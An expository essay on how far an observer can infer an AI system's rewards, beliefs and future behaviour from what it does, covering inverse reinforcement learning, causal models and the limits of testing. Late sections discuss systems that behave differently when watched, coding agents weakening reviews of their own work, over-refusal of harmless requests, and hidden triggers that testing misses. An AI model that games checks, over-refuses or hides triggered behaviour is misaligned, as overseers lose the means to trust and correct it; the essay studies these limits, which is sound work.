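An *optimal* agent only takes the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent may take any action but favours better ones. It picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes a and then acts optimally, and β sets how reliably it picks the better action. A *maximal causal entropy* agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it tends to avoid plans that one slip would ruin. It might take a direct train even though a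 route with several changes is slightly faster when every connection works.

Under all three assumptions, the observer cannot detect *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward function

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it again on departure, so after discounting the potentials cancel along any path, except for that of the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

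Suppose the corridor robot has a discount of 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the dock. We then give square 3 a potential of 10 and the other squares 0. Stepping onto square 3 now gives a reward of 9. Stepping off on the next step gives −10, which is discounted to −9, so the robot gains nothing by passing through. Staying there doesn't help either, since each extra step on the square gives −1. The robot still goes to its dock, although its new reward function seems to describe a robot that cares a lot about square 3.

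The observer also cannot tell how an agent divides its reward among the possible results of a single action. If the robot's wheels slip one time in ten, a reward of −1 for each successful step and 9 for each slip averages zero, so a robot with these rewards will behave exactly like one with a reward of zero for both results.

Skalse and Abate prove that for the two noisy kinds of agent, there is no other ambiguity. An observer who has made the right assumption about the planner can therefore rank every possible policy as the agent's own reward function would, at least in the environment where the observations took place. A Boltzmann-rational agent, for example, makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so the frequencies show how much reward each mistake loses. An optimal agent reveals less, because it never shows how bad its second-best action would have been. The observer can learn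 which policies are best, provided the agent sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best, but not how the other policies compare.

### The same reward in a new place

These guarantees no longer hold when conditions change. Suppose an engineer infers the reward function with the potential on square 3 and gives it to a new robot with a discount of 0.5. Stepping onto square 3 still earns 9 and each further step there still loses 1, but at the new discount the later penalties total only 1. The new robot will therefore leave the dock and stand on square 3 for ever, whereas with the original reward function it would have stayed on the dock.

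Changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.89 would do no harm here if the potential were 10, but it would if the potential were 1,000, and the old robot's behaviour doesn't limit how large the potential can be. Similarly, attributing a love of slipping to the robot makes no difference until someone changes the wheels.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens under all three assumptions for any change, however small, in the discount or in what the actions lead to. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means two functions rank all policies alike and 1 is the distance between a function and its exact opposite. After such a change, functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at a distance of 1.

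Observers who are wrong about the planner face similar trouble. If they treat an agent as Boltzmann-rational, they can be wrong about β and still rank policies correctly, but no other error is safe. If they only need to find the best policy, they can make other errors too, as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. But the slightest error about the agent's discount, or about how its environment works, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which Skalse and Abate consider very large. Tiny errors in the record of the agent's behaviour can also mislead observers, although their proof uses agents that are almost indifferent to everything, and Skalse and Abate doubt that such agents are common.

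These are all worst cases, so they rule out a guarantee but do not show that inference usually fails. An engineer who rejects reward functions with enormous potentials or a strong preference for slipping will often be right, but cannot reject them on the basis of the robot's behaviour, which fits them perfectly.

The usual assumptions are likely to fail for humans. Much behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying it scores −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising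 is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise.

If someone buys a gym membership planning to go and then doesn't, an observer who assumes that they discount the future by a constant factor per step would have to conclude that they enjoy buying memberships. Only this kind of discounting rules out such reversals. Skalse and Abate show that for agents that discount in any other way, behaviour does not in general contain enough information to identify even the best policy.

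### A creature that always picks A

So far, the observer has known roughly how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption, but their observer knows the environment and the complete policy, including what the system would do in situations that have never arisen. Real observers know much less, especially if the system acts differently when it is being watched. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer only has to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

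Consider a creature that picks A whenever someone offers it A or B. At least three accounts fit.

| What the creature wants | How it plans | What it picks | What a helper should give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It picks whatever it scores highest | A | A |
| B | It picks whatever it scores lowest | A | B |
| Nothing | It does A regardless of any reward | A | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem generalises the table. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p return π for every reward function. So no amount of observed behaviour can rule out any reward function.

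Amin and Singh remove a different ambiguity by putting their agent in a new environment and seeing which hypothesis fails. That would not help here, because the observer already knows what the creature would do in every environment, and all three accounts predict it correctly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a helper could do by acting on the wrong account. The *regret* of a policy is the total reward the best policy would have earned minus what this policy earns. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the creature's rewards lie between −1 and 1. A helper who always hands over A has a regret of 2, the maximum, if the creature values A at −1 and B at 1. A helper who tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and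 even perfect knowledge of the creature's behaviour does not let the helper guarantee a lower one.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler accounts does not solve this problem, though most people will feel that the creature obviously wants A and that the other accounts are needlessly complicated. Scientists have good reason to prefer simple hypotheses, and doing so does solve similar problems for many other kinds of inference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

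Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But it takes very little extra code to turn the policy into a degenerate account. One way is to set every reward to zero and use a planner that always returns the policy. Another is to give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This second account is sensible for a creature with a single choice, since it just means that the creature wants what it chose, but it implies that people want every typing error they make.

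Compressing the behaviour isn't enough to single out a true goal. "Go to the dock" is much shorter than a list of the robot's moves in a thousand different corridors, but an account on which the robot wants nothing can use the same compression, much as Orseau's devices could use an agent's planner.

Simplicity is even less useful for ruling out the account on which the creature wants B. Like the account on which the robot hates its dock and chooses what it hates most, this one only puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, which makes the program hardly any longer.

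Armstrong and Mindermann go further and suggest that a reasonable account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to specify its strength for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as rational, between and within cultures, and may change their minds when someone reorders the questions. All this makes the suggestion plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. Their argument doesn't depend on it, since the account with two minus signs is just as much of a problem if the conjecture is false.

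A more serious weakness is that a program's length depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages, such as one that shortens the sensible account to "0" and makes every other account extremely long. They therefore require a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations such as negation briefly, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable".

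Small differences in program length also have a large effect. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, and 20 bits about a million to 1. So an observer whose language needed 20 extra bits to say "picks the worst option" could reasonably all but dismiss the perverse account. But someone whose language had a short word for picking the worst, and built "picks the best" out of it, would reach the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, and nothing the creature did could show which of them was right.

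Other repairs also fail. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the account in which the system wants nothing, because that account runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the simplest degenerate accounts, but mixtures of those accounts can meet the requirement by dividing the complexity between the two. The account that negates both the planner and the reward function also meets it.

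Armstrong and Mindermann give a milder, everyday example of the problem, in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting as though he has them. She calls. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confident betting means he does. An observer who knows neither her wants nor her beliefs can't tell which explanation is right, because both lead to the same call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would show what she wants, but only if the observer assumes that she plans sensibly.

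People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that, given a few of them, the rest could be learned from observation.

### The patient study of friendly aliens

An optimist might reply with a thought experiment. Suppose thousands of brilliant people spend many generations studying an intelligent alien species whose values and biases both differ from ours. The aliens are easy to visit and cooperate fully. It is hard to believe that we would still have no idea what they value. If we then succeeded with a second species and a third, the work would begin to resemble physics, which also infers hidden laws from observations. We can in principle describe mathematically how to infer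 physical laws, by weighing every computable hypothesis according to its brevity and its fit with the data, so we should be able to do the same for values. The optimist might add that anyone who denies this seems to be saying that one human can never understand another's values.

The last point is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the optimist wants. We do understand each other, so some assumptions must make the inference possible, and Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. But this doesn't show that the aliens' students could do without such assumptions, and the comparison with physics suggests that they could not. Physicists test theories by their predictions, and if two theories are observationally equivalent, leaving the choice between them open does no practical harm. But someone deciding whether to give the creature A or B has to choose between accounts of what it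 wants that predict the same behaviour, and generations of study could perfect those predictions without helping to make that choice.

The aliens are cooperative and can tell us what they want and which mistakes they regret, but what they say is also behaviour that we have to interpret. A creature that wanted B and planned as badly as possible would tell us that it wanted A. We can use what the aliens say only if we assume that they mostly mean it and are mostly right about themselves, which is close to what philosophers call the principle of charity.

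The optimist also assumes that the system has a definite set of values to find. An alien or a person might instead consist of several processes with different goals, or have wants that change over time or with the options available. A committee, for example, makes decisions, but there may be no fact about what it wants beyond what its members would agree to after enough discussion.

If aliens evolved, we have good reason to assume that they want roughly what they seem to want. Selection acts on behaviour, so it wouldn't favour a creature that wants to eat and plans well over one that wants to starve and plans perfectly badly, since both would eat. But the second creature is very unlikely to evolve, because its reversed goal and its reversed planning would each be fatal without the other, so both would have to appear at once. The optimist is therefore probably right about evolved aliens. This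 argument depends on how the aliens came to exist, so it doesn't apply to a probe.

### Recovering what training rewarded

Two recent projects apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. In both, the researchers compare a model before and after a round of training. They know what the training rewarded, so they can check whether they inferred the reward correctly.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained copies of open models to write less toxic text, with rewards from an automatic toxicity classifier. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They then gave the original and the trained copy the same prompts and looked for a reward function, a weighted sum of features of the text, that would score the trained copy's text higher. They kept a probability distribution over all possible weights, rather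 than choosing a single set, and updated it over five rounds of data.

The inferred reward correctly identified the trained copy's text 75 per cent of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the training had rewarded helpfulness instead, accuracy was about 73 per cent for both models.

A harder test was to train fresh copies of the original model on the inferred reward. Copies trained on the reward from the second round or later became about as non-toxic as those trained with the classifier itself. But when the reward came from the first round, the copies learned to avoid toxic words by writing nonsense, and one completed a prompt with just "Edit. And". A reward function can therefore describe a model's behaviour fairly well and still produce very bad behaviour when something optimises for it.

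Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of their distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. Five rounds of inference left the distribution far narrower than one round did, but accuracy was 75 per cent with five rounds and 76 per cent with one. The narrowing shows greater confidence about which of the weighted sums available to the method is right, but the model's real objective may not be one of them. The spread of the distribution was more useful as a warning. When the researchers planted irrelevant marker words in some prompts, disagreement among the remaining reward functions separated the affected texts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6.

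In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a neural network as the reward function. They assume that training multiplies the original model's probability of each response by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here R is the response's reward, and β measures how strongly training held the model close to the original. The reward therefore reflects what training changed. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first answer's reward must be higher by β ln 4, or about 1.39β. The network learns these rewards through the task of telling the trained model's response apart from four responses by the original.

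Beigi and colleagues tested this on versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained with five different known reward models. The reconstructed rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, and both ranked pairs of responses the same way 84 to 88 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the models they were meant to match in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, so it had little overall preference between them.

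That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standard technique that trains a model directly on the same pairs of responses, without producing a separate reward function, did slightly better, at 49.6 per cent against 48.1. Evidently, one can copy a policy without inferring its goal. The agreement with the known reward models is better evidence, but researchers can check it only when they already know the reward model.

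The reconstructed reward does have a practical use. Beigi and colleagues split it into features and looked for those that were unusually active when a model earned a high score without doing what its trainers intended. Penalising these features cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and it still refused harmful ones about as often as before. They needed perhaps 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault to find the features, so the method works best on faults somebody has already noticed.

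Neither project refutes Armstrong and Mindermann, because both rely on the assumption that the trained model favours what it has learned to write more often. Under the opposite assumption, every inferred reward would change sign and fit the data equally well. The projects' assumption is reasonable because the researchers know from running the training that it makes high-scoring responses more likely, but an observer who had only the model's outputs would not know this.

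Moreover, these methods recover the reward used to train the model, not its internal objective. An auditor of Hubinger's maze agent could recover the reward "reach a door" almost perfectly and still not know where the agent would go if the doors were blue.

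## Can you infer what it believes and predict it in new situations?

If someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella when leaving the house, they probably expect rain. Someone who burns easily might take one because they expect sun, and a child who loves getting soaked will leave it at home on days when they expect a downpour. As with Alice's call at poker, an observer who knows what someone wants can work out what they believe, and one who knows what they believe can often work out what they want, but an observer who sees only the action can't work out either.

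Richens and colleagues describe three tasks, each of which uses two of a system's goal, world model and policy to find the third. Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find the goal, subject to the ambiguities of reward functions. The third task uses a policy and a goal to find the world model. Someone who meets an unfamiliar system may know only part of its policy, which is not enough for any of these tasks.

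Knowing a system's goal is not enough to predict what it will do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza, but whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it will set the pizza down in traffic.

### Attributing both at once

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* treats a system's goals and beliefs together rather than trying to separate them. Its observer knows the system's policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment in which that policy makes sense. The environment responds to each action with a sensor reading, and produces a success signal, which the system can't see, whenever the system achieves the goal. If no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success, the observer may treat the environment as a description of what the system believes and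 wants. For the umbrella, the environment could be a rainy street where success means arriving dry, or a sunny street where success means arriving without sunburn. It doesn't have to resemble the real street, because beliefs can be false.

Every system fits at least one such description. For any system that does not act at random, the observer can imagine an environment in which any single departure from what the system does would make success impossible, so that the system's policy is the only optimal one. This is another version of the creature that wants to do exactly what it does, so being optimal for something is not evidence of being an agent. Unlike Orseau's calculation, the formalism cannot rank these descriptions. Limits on a system's memory and computation may eventually provide a way to do so, but that work has barely begun.

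The formalism does show how closely goals and beliefs are tangled. Suppose a system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it lands in room X, and if it fails, it lands in room Y, but it can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The system needs only one success, so it should choose B even though it is nine times as likely to be in X, because in X it has already succeeded and its choice makes no difference.

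An observer who sees the system choose B might conclude that it is sure it is in room Y. In the formalism, it acts as if it had learned that it has not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. Its apparent overconfidence comes from its goal. An observer who thought the system wanted as many successes as possible would attribute a false belief to it, even though it is making no mistake.

### Causes and interventions

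To predict what a system will do after a shift, an observer needs to know what the system expects the shift to change, which depends on its beliefs about causes. Smoke and fire often occur together, so seeing smoke is evidence of fire, but as Levine points out, making smoke with a smoke machine does not make fire more likely. Someone who knew only how often smoke and fire occur together could not predict the effect of turning on the smoke machine.

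A *causal model* lists some variables and gives each one a mechanism, which sets its value from other variables and from chance. An *intervention* replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. The smoke machine, for example, replaces the mechanism that normally produces smoke but not the one that produces fire. Many shifts are interventions, but some are not, such as the arrival of a new variable.

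Levine applies the idea to a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will keep making a cold room colder. It holds the temperature steady only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. A system that could still hold the temperature steady after this and many other rewirings would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

### Two models of the same patients

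Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far a system's past behaviour determines what it will do after its environment changes. They make generous assumptions. The system has a causal model and always picks the decision with the best average result according to that model. The observer knows which result the system is trying to achieve and can measure it. The system is also *grounded*, which means its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where it trained. The observer has seen enough cases to know all the relevant frequencies, so there is no uncertainty from small samples.

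In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but nobody can see which kind a patient is. The AI is about to receive patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | What works at the usual pressure | What works at level 1, first model | What works at level 1, second model |
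|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Level 0 | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Level 0 | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B only | A only |

Without the second drug, both models predict that A will work for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. The models also give the same success rate for each treatment at each level of blood pressure. No record of the AI's decisions and their results could favour one model over the other.

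With the second drug, under the first model, A has a success rate of 0.2 and B has a success rate of 0.8. Under the second model, the rates are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. An AI with the first model will keep prescribing B, and an AI with the second model will switch to A.

The models disagree only about kinds 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is normally at level 0. Nobody has seen how these patients respond at level 1, so a grounded AI could believe anything about that response. Kinds 1 and 4, who make up 40 per cent of all patients, are already at level 1, and both models have to match what happens to them. B works for all of them and A for half, so after the shift B's overall success rate must be between 0.4 and 1, and A's between 0.2 and 0.8. The AI might therefore expect B to do anything from 0.4 worse than A to 0.8 better.

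A trial of the second drug would show doctors which treatment works, but not which treatment the AI expects to work, unless the AI also learned from the trial.

### When can an observer rule something out?

Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the evidence makes some other decision better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two treatments to choose from. If there were ten, the observer of a weakly predictable AI might know only that it will not use the most dangerous one, which could still be very useful.

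An observer can rule out a treatment when its highest possible success rate is below the lowest possible rate of another. This is easier if the new conditions were common in training. Suppose 90 per cent of patients in training had been at level 1, and that B again worked for all of those patients and A for half. B's success rate after the shift would be at least 0.9 and A's at most 0.55, so the AI would certainly prescribe B. With these treatments, the prediction is certain once more than two thirds of patients in training are at level 1. A system that has trained in several environments is also easier to predict, because its model has to be right about all of them.

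Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table gives the range of advantages the AI might expect B to have over A when the second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1. The last row instead gives the range when the shift is unknown.

| What the observer assumes | B's expected advantage over A |
|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and its goal is known | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 to 0.88 |
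| The AI has its own idea of health, and counts as healthy at least 90 per cent of patients whom the doctors' measure counts as healthy | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI has its own idea of health, and nobody knows how it relates to the doctors' measure | −1 to 1 |
| The AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what | −1 to 1 |

The fourth row shows the same problem as the umbrella example. If the goal could be anything, you can't use behaviour in training to predict behaviour after the shift. The third row is more encouraging, because knowing the goal roughly is nearly as good here as knowing it exactly. But this still depends on the assumption that the AI's idea of health and the doctors' measure go together in training, and an observer who sees only the AI's prescriptions can't check this directly.

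The last row matters in practice because people often know that conditions have changed without knowing how. If a hospital tells the AI only that its new patients differ in blood pressure, we can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI has done in the past. Bellot and colleagues show that data on the new patients can help in principle. In their example, though, 90 per cent of an older population is at level 1, compared with 40 per cent in training, and knowing this still doesn't let their method rule out either treatment.

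Some beliefs stay hidden even without a shift. One definition of fairness asks whether a person would have had the same result if they had belonged to a different group. Suppose a decision works for 70 per cent of one group. The AI might believe that, had those same people belonged to the other group, it would have worked for none of them, all of them, or any share in between. Nothing the observer sees can narrow that range, so behaviour can't show whether the AI thinks its own decisions are fair in this sense.

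Like the results on reward functions, these results limit what we can infer with certainty from behaviour. The second medical model is strange, because it implies that at level 1, treatment A works for everyone whose pressure used to be at level 0, and treatment B works for none of them. A doctor might be right to bet that the AI has not learned this model, but nothing in the AI's record supports that bet.

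### Watching for the switch

An observer who can set up many shifts will learn much more. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter gives the condition to a chosen proportion of patients, tells the agent the proportion, and finds the point at which the agent switches treatments.

Suppose the agent thinks that B cures half of all patients, and that A cures 80 per cent of those with the condition and 20 per cent of those without. It will switch from B to A when half of the patients have the condition, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it thought that A cured only 60 per cent of those with the condition, it would switch when three quarters of the patients had it. Each switching point gives the observer one equation about the agent's beliefs, and further interventions give more equations.

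In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that chooses optimally under every intervention in a large family. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects its success. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, its choices determine an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall while the shortfall is small. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable makes results more erratic without changing their average.

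The agent must know which intervention is in force, and the observer must know the agent's goal. The proof also excludes decisions that change the conditions on which success depends, so it doesn't cover the corridor robot, which changes its position with every step.

This result is consistent with the discouraging one about the medical AI, whose observer saw only one environment. But it requires watching the agent under so many shifts that many of the situations the observer wanted to predict will no longer be new. The observer could still use the resulting model to predict what the agent would do if given a different task, because Richens and Everitt show that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any objective that depends on the same variables.

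### Reading a world model out of a policy

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does apply to the corridor robot if the robot accepts instructions. A step right from square 3 reaches square 4 with probability 0.9, because the wheels sometimes slip. To find out whether the robot's policy reflects this, an observer gives it a choice of two goals. Both require it to keep returning to square 3 until it has tried the step ten times. It achieves the first goal if at most r of the attempts succeed, and the second if more than r do. It must choose with its opening move, going left for the first goal and right for the second.

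When r is 8, the first goal has a probability of 0.26 and the second 0.74, so a competent robot goes right. When r is 9, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it goes left. The observer sees the switch and concludes that the robot's policy treats nine successes in ten as typical, without looking inside the robot or needing it to state a probability.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. The agent must achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could manage. If it does this for goals with up to n steps in sequence, an observer can extract an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P with an error of at most

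|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals of 101 steps will still reveal the probability of 0.9 to within 0.06. Goals of 401 steps, about four times as long, halve the maximum error to 0.03, because it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the goal's length.

The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the robot's motor burns out once in a thousand steps, the error in that probability could be about 0.006 for goals of 101 steps, six times the probability itself. So an agent can be good at long tasks but badly wrong about unlikely accidents, which are often what an observer most wants to know about.

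This method reveals nothing about the transition probabilities when applied to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave optimally without its policy placing any limit on those probabilities. It needs only to identify the action most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work. This helps explain why the theorem relies on long goals, in which the exact probabilities start to affect the choice.

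They also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions. The agents learned from random wandering in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every one of them failed some goals completely. The average error in the extracted models still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Good average performance was enough for the method to work in this small world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that elsewhere.

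### Fewer goals, and agents that roll dice

If an agent tosses a coin to choose between the two goals, its choice reveals nothing about its world model, and it still gets at least half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent with a failure rate below one half cannot hide its model completely by choosing at random. It has to lean towards the easier goal whenever the difference in difficulty is large enough, and an observer who knows how strongly it leans can extract a model, though a less accurate one.

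Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals from agents that don't randomise. Offering the agent a choice between two goals, such as "succeed r times in a row" and "slip once", is enough. If the robot prefers 21 successes in a row to one slip, but prefers one slip to 22 successes, its probability of success must lie between about 0.897 and 0.901. The error is nearly inversely proportional to the length of the goals.

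The result also covers agents that can't see everything. Even an agent that sees nothing can be optimal, and its first choice will still reveal the true probabilities, because the goals refer to the real state of the world. Such an agent might achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations, and the proof would no longer apply. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could extract in that case.

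### Competence in some places only

A small weakness can cause frequent failure on a long goal. A system that does 1 per cent worse than it could on one step will do very badly on a goal that repeats the step 500 times, since 0.99 to the power of 500 is less than 0.01. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad class of agents. Unless such an agent is optimal, then for any failure rate below 100 per cent, there is a goal long enough to make it fail more often than that. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds, because it requires competence on only a small set of goals of a fixed length, but we shouldn't expect one failure rate to describe an agent across all goals.

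Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. When an agent passes, one part of the error in its implied model is inversely proportional to the length of the goals, and the rest depends on the agent's failure rate. For goals of length 100 in one test, their error bound was 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem.

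They also tried this in a maze with 625 squares. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often went round in circles. The check requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it. The method can therefore confirm that a system knows something the observer already knows, but it is less help with a probe that may know things nobody on Earth does.

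When a transition fails the check, the paper makes no claim about the agent's beliefs, because bad planning and a false world model can cause the same failure. The paper proves that an observer can always construct a false world model under which an incompetent agent looks competent.

### In the policy or in the system?

Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the extracted model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A robot that worked from a stored list could yield the same model as one that calculated the odds. The method can also miss knowledge that a system has. A system with an excellent world model but a poor planner would fail the goals, and its choices might then reveal very little about that model.

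The original theorem recovers the true probabilities, because a competent agent's choices have to reflect them. To recover beliefs, which may be false, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent has a world model and acts nearly optimally according to that model, whether or not it does well in reality. The same procedure then returns the agent's own model. A robot that thought its wheels slipped half the time would switch goals when r reached 5, and the observer could infer its mistaken belief from that switch. But the observer has to assume that the robot is sincerely pursuing the goal and planning sensibly, the same assumption needed to infer a belief from an umbrella.

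Even a perfect extracted model may be the wrong kind for predicting behaviour after the environment changes. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a control room always come on at the same moment. An agent can know exactly when they come on, and plan perfectly for any goal in that room, without knowing whether the light triggers the alarm or the alarm triggers the light. If someone removes the bulb, an observer with the extracted model can't tell whether the agent will expect the alarm to sound. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

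## What does passing a test show?

A hospital can try out a medical AI on invented patients before using it on real ones, and a company can put thousands of awkward requests to a language model before selling it. If nothing goes wrong, the tester has to decide how much weight to give the clean record. This is a statistical question as long as the system, like a lift, behaves the same whether or not it is being watched. The question is harder when the system can tell a test from real use.

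### The rule of three

Suppose an indifferent system fails with the same probability p every time somebody uses it, and it has just passed n independent tests. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so the tester looks for the rate at which it would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100, and after 3,000, at most 1 in 1,000.

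At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a system that people use a million times could fail 1,000 times. To lower the limit to one expected failure in a million uses, the tester would need 3 million tests without a failure.

The 95 per cent means that a tester who always follows the rule will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the tester believed before the tests. If the tester initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, Bayes' rule gives almost exactly the same limit. Someone who has watched a thousand similar lifts run for decades can conclude more from the same tests.

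The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand tests made by rewording 30 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, and a system that passes all 30 could still have a failure rate of 10 per cent.

A more troublesome assumption is that the tests resemble real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce examined real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. A language model searched for cases where the agent had weakened the review of its work without permission, and marked a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. It found severe cases in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, but in 0.0 per cent of 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, which after rounding means one case at most. Even with one case, the reasoning behind the rule of three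 would put the failure rate below about 0.13 per cent, less than a tenth of the rate in the public sessions. That bound applies only to Transluce's mix of models, users and tasks.

### A lock that nobody knows about

Random testing is poor at finding failures that need a particular trigger. Suppose a sealed box opens only when someone enters the right six-digit code on its keypad. A tester who doesn't know this and tries 3,000 six-digit numbers at random has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing the code, and will probably report that the keypad does nothing.

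A systematic tester can do better by arranging the digits so that every press after the fifth completes a new six-digit number. This takes 1,000,005 presses, or about twelve days at one press a second. A ten-digit code would take 317 years. Yet the longer lock is hardly more complicated, because a lock only has to keep track of how much of the code the latest presses match. Each extra digit adds one internal state to the lock and multiplies the tester's work by ten.

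Edward Moore worked out the general theory in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, and an experimenter can press keys and see outputs but cannot open the case. Moore proved that for any experiment on such a machine, some other machine would give the same outputs, but a further experiment could distinguish the two. For instance, however many codes a tester tries on a box with a dead keypad, the box responds just as a lock would if its code were longer than any of them.

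He also proved that a finite experiment is enough to identify a machine if the experimenter knows an upper limit on its number of states and knows that it can always get from any state to any other. But machines built like combination locks show that the length of the experiment may have to grow exponentially with the number of states. For a language model, a limit on the number of states exists but is far too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces gives 125 trillion possible triggers that are only three pieces long.

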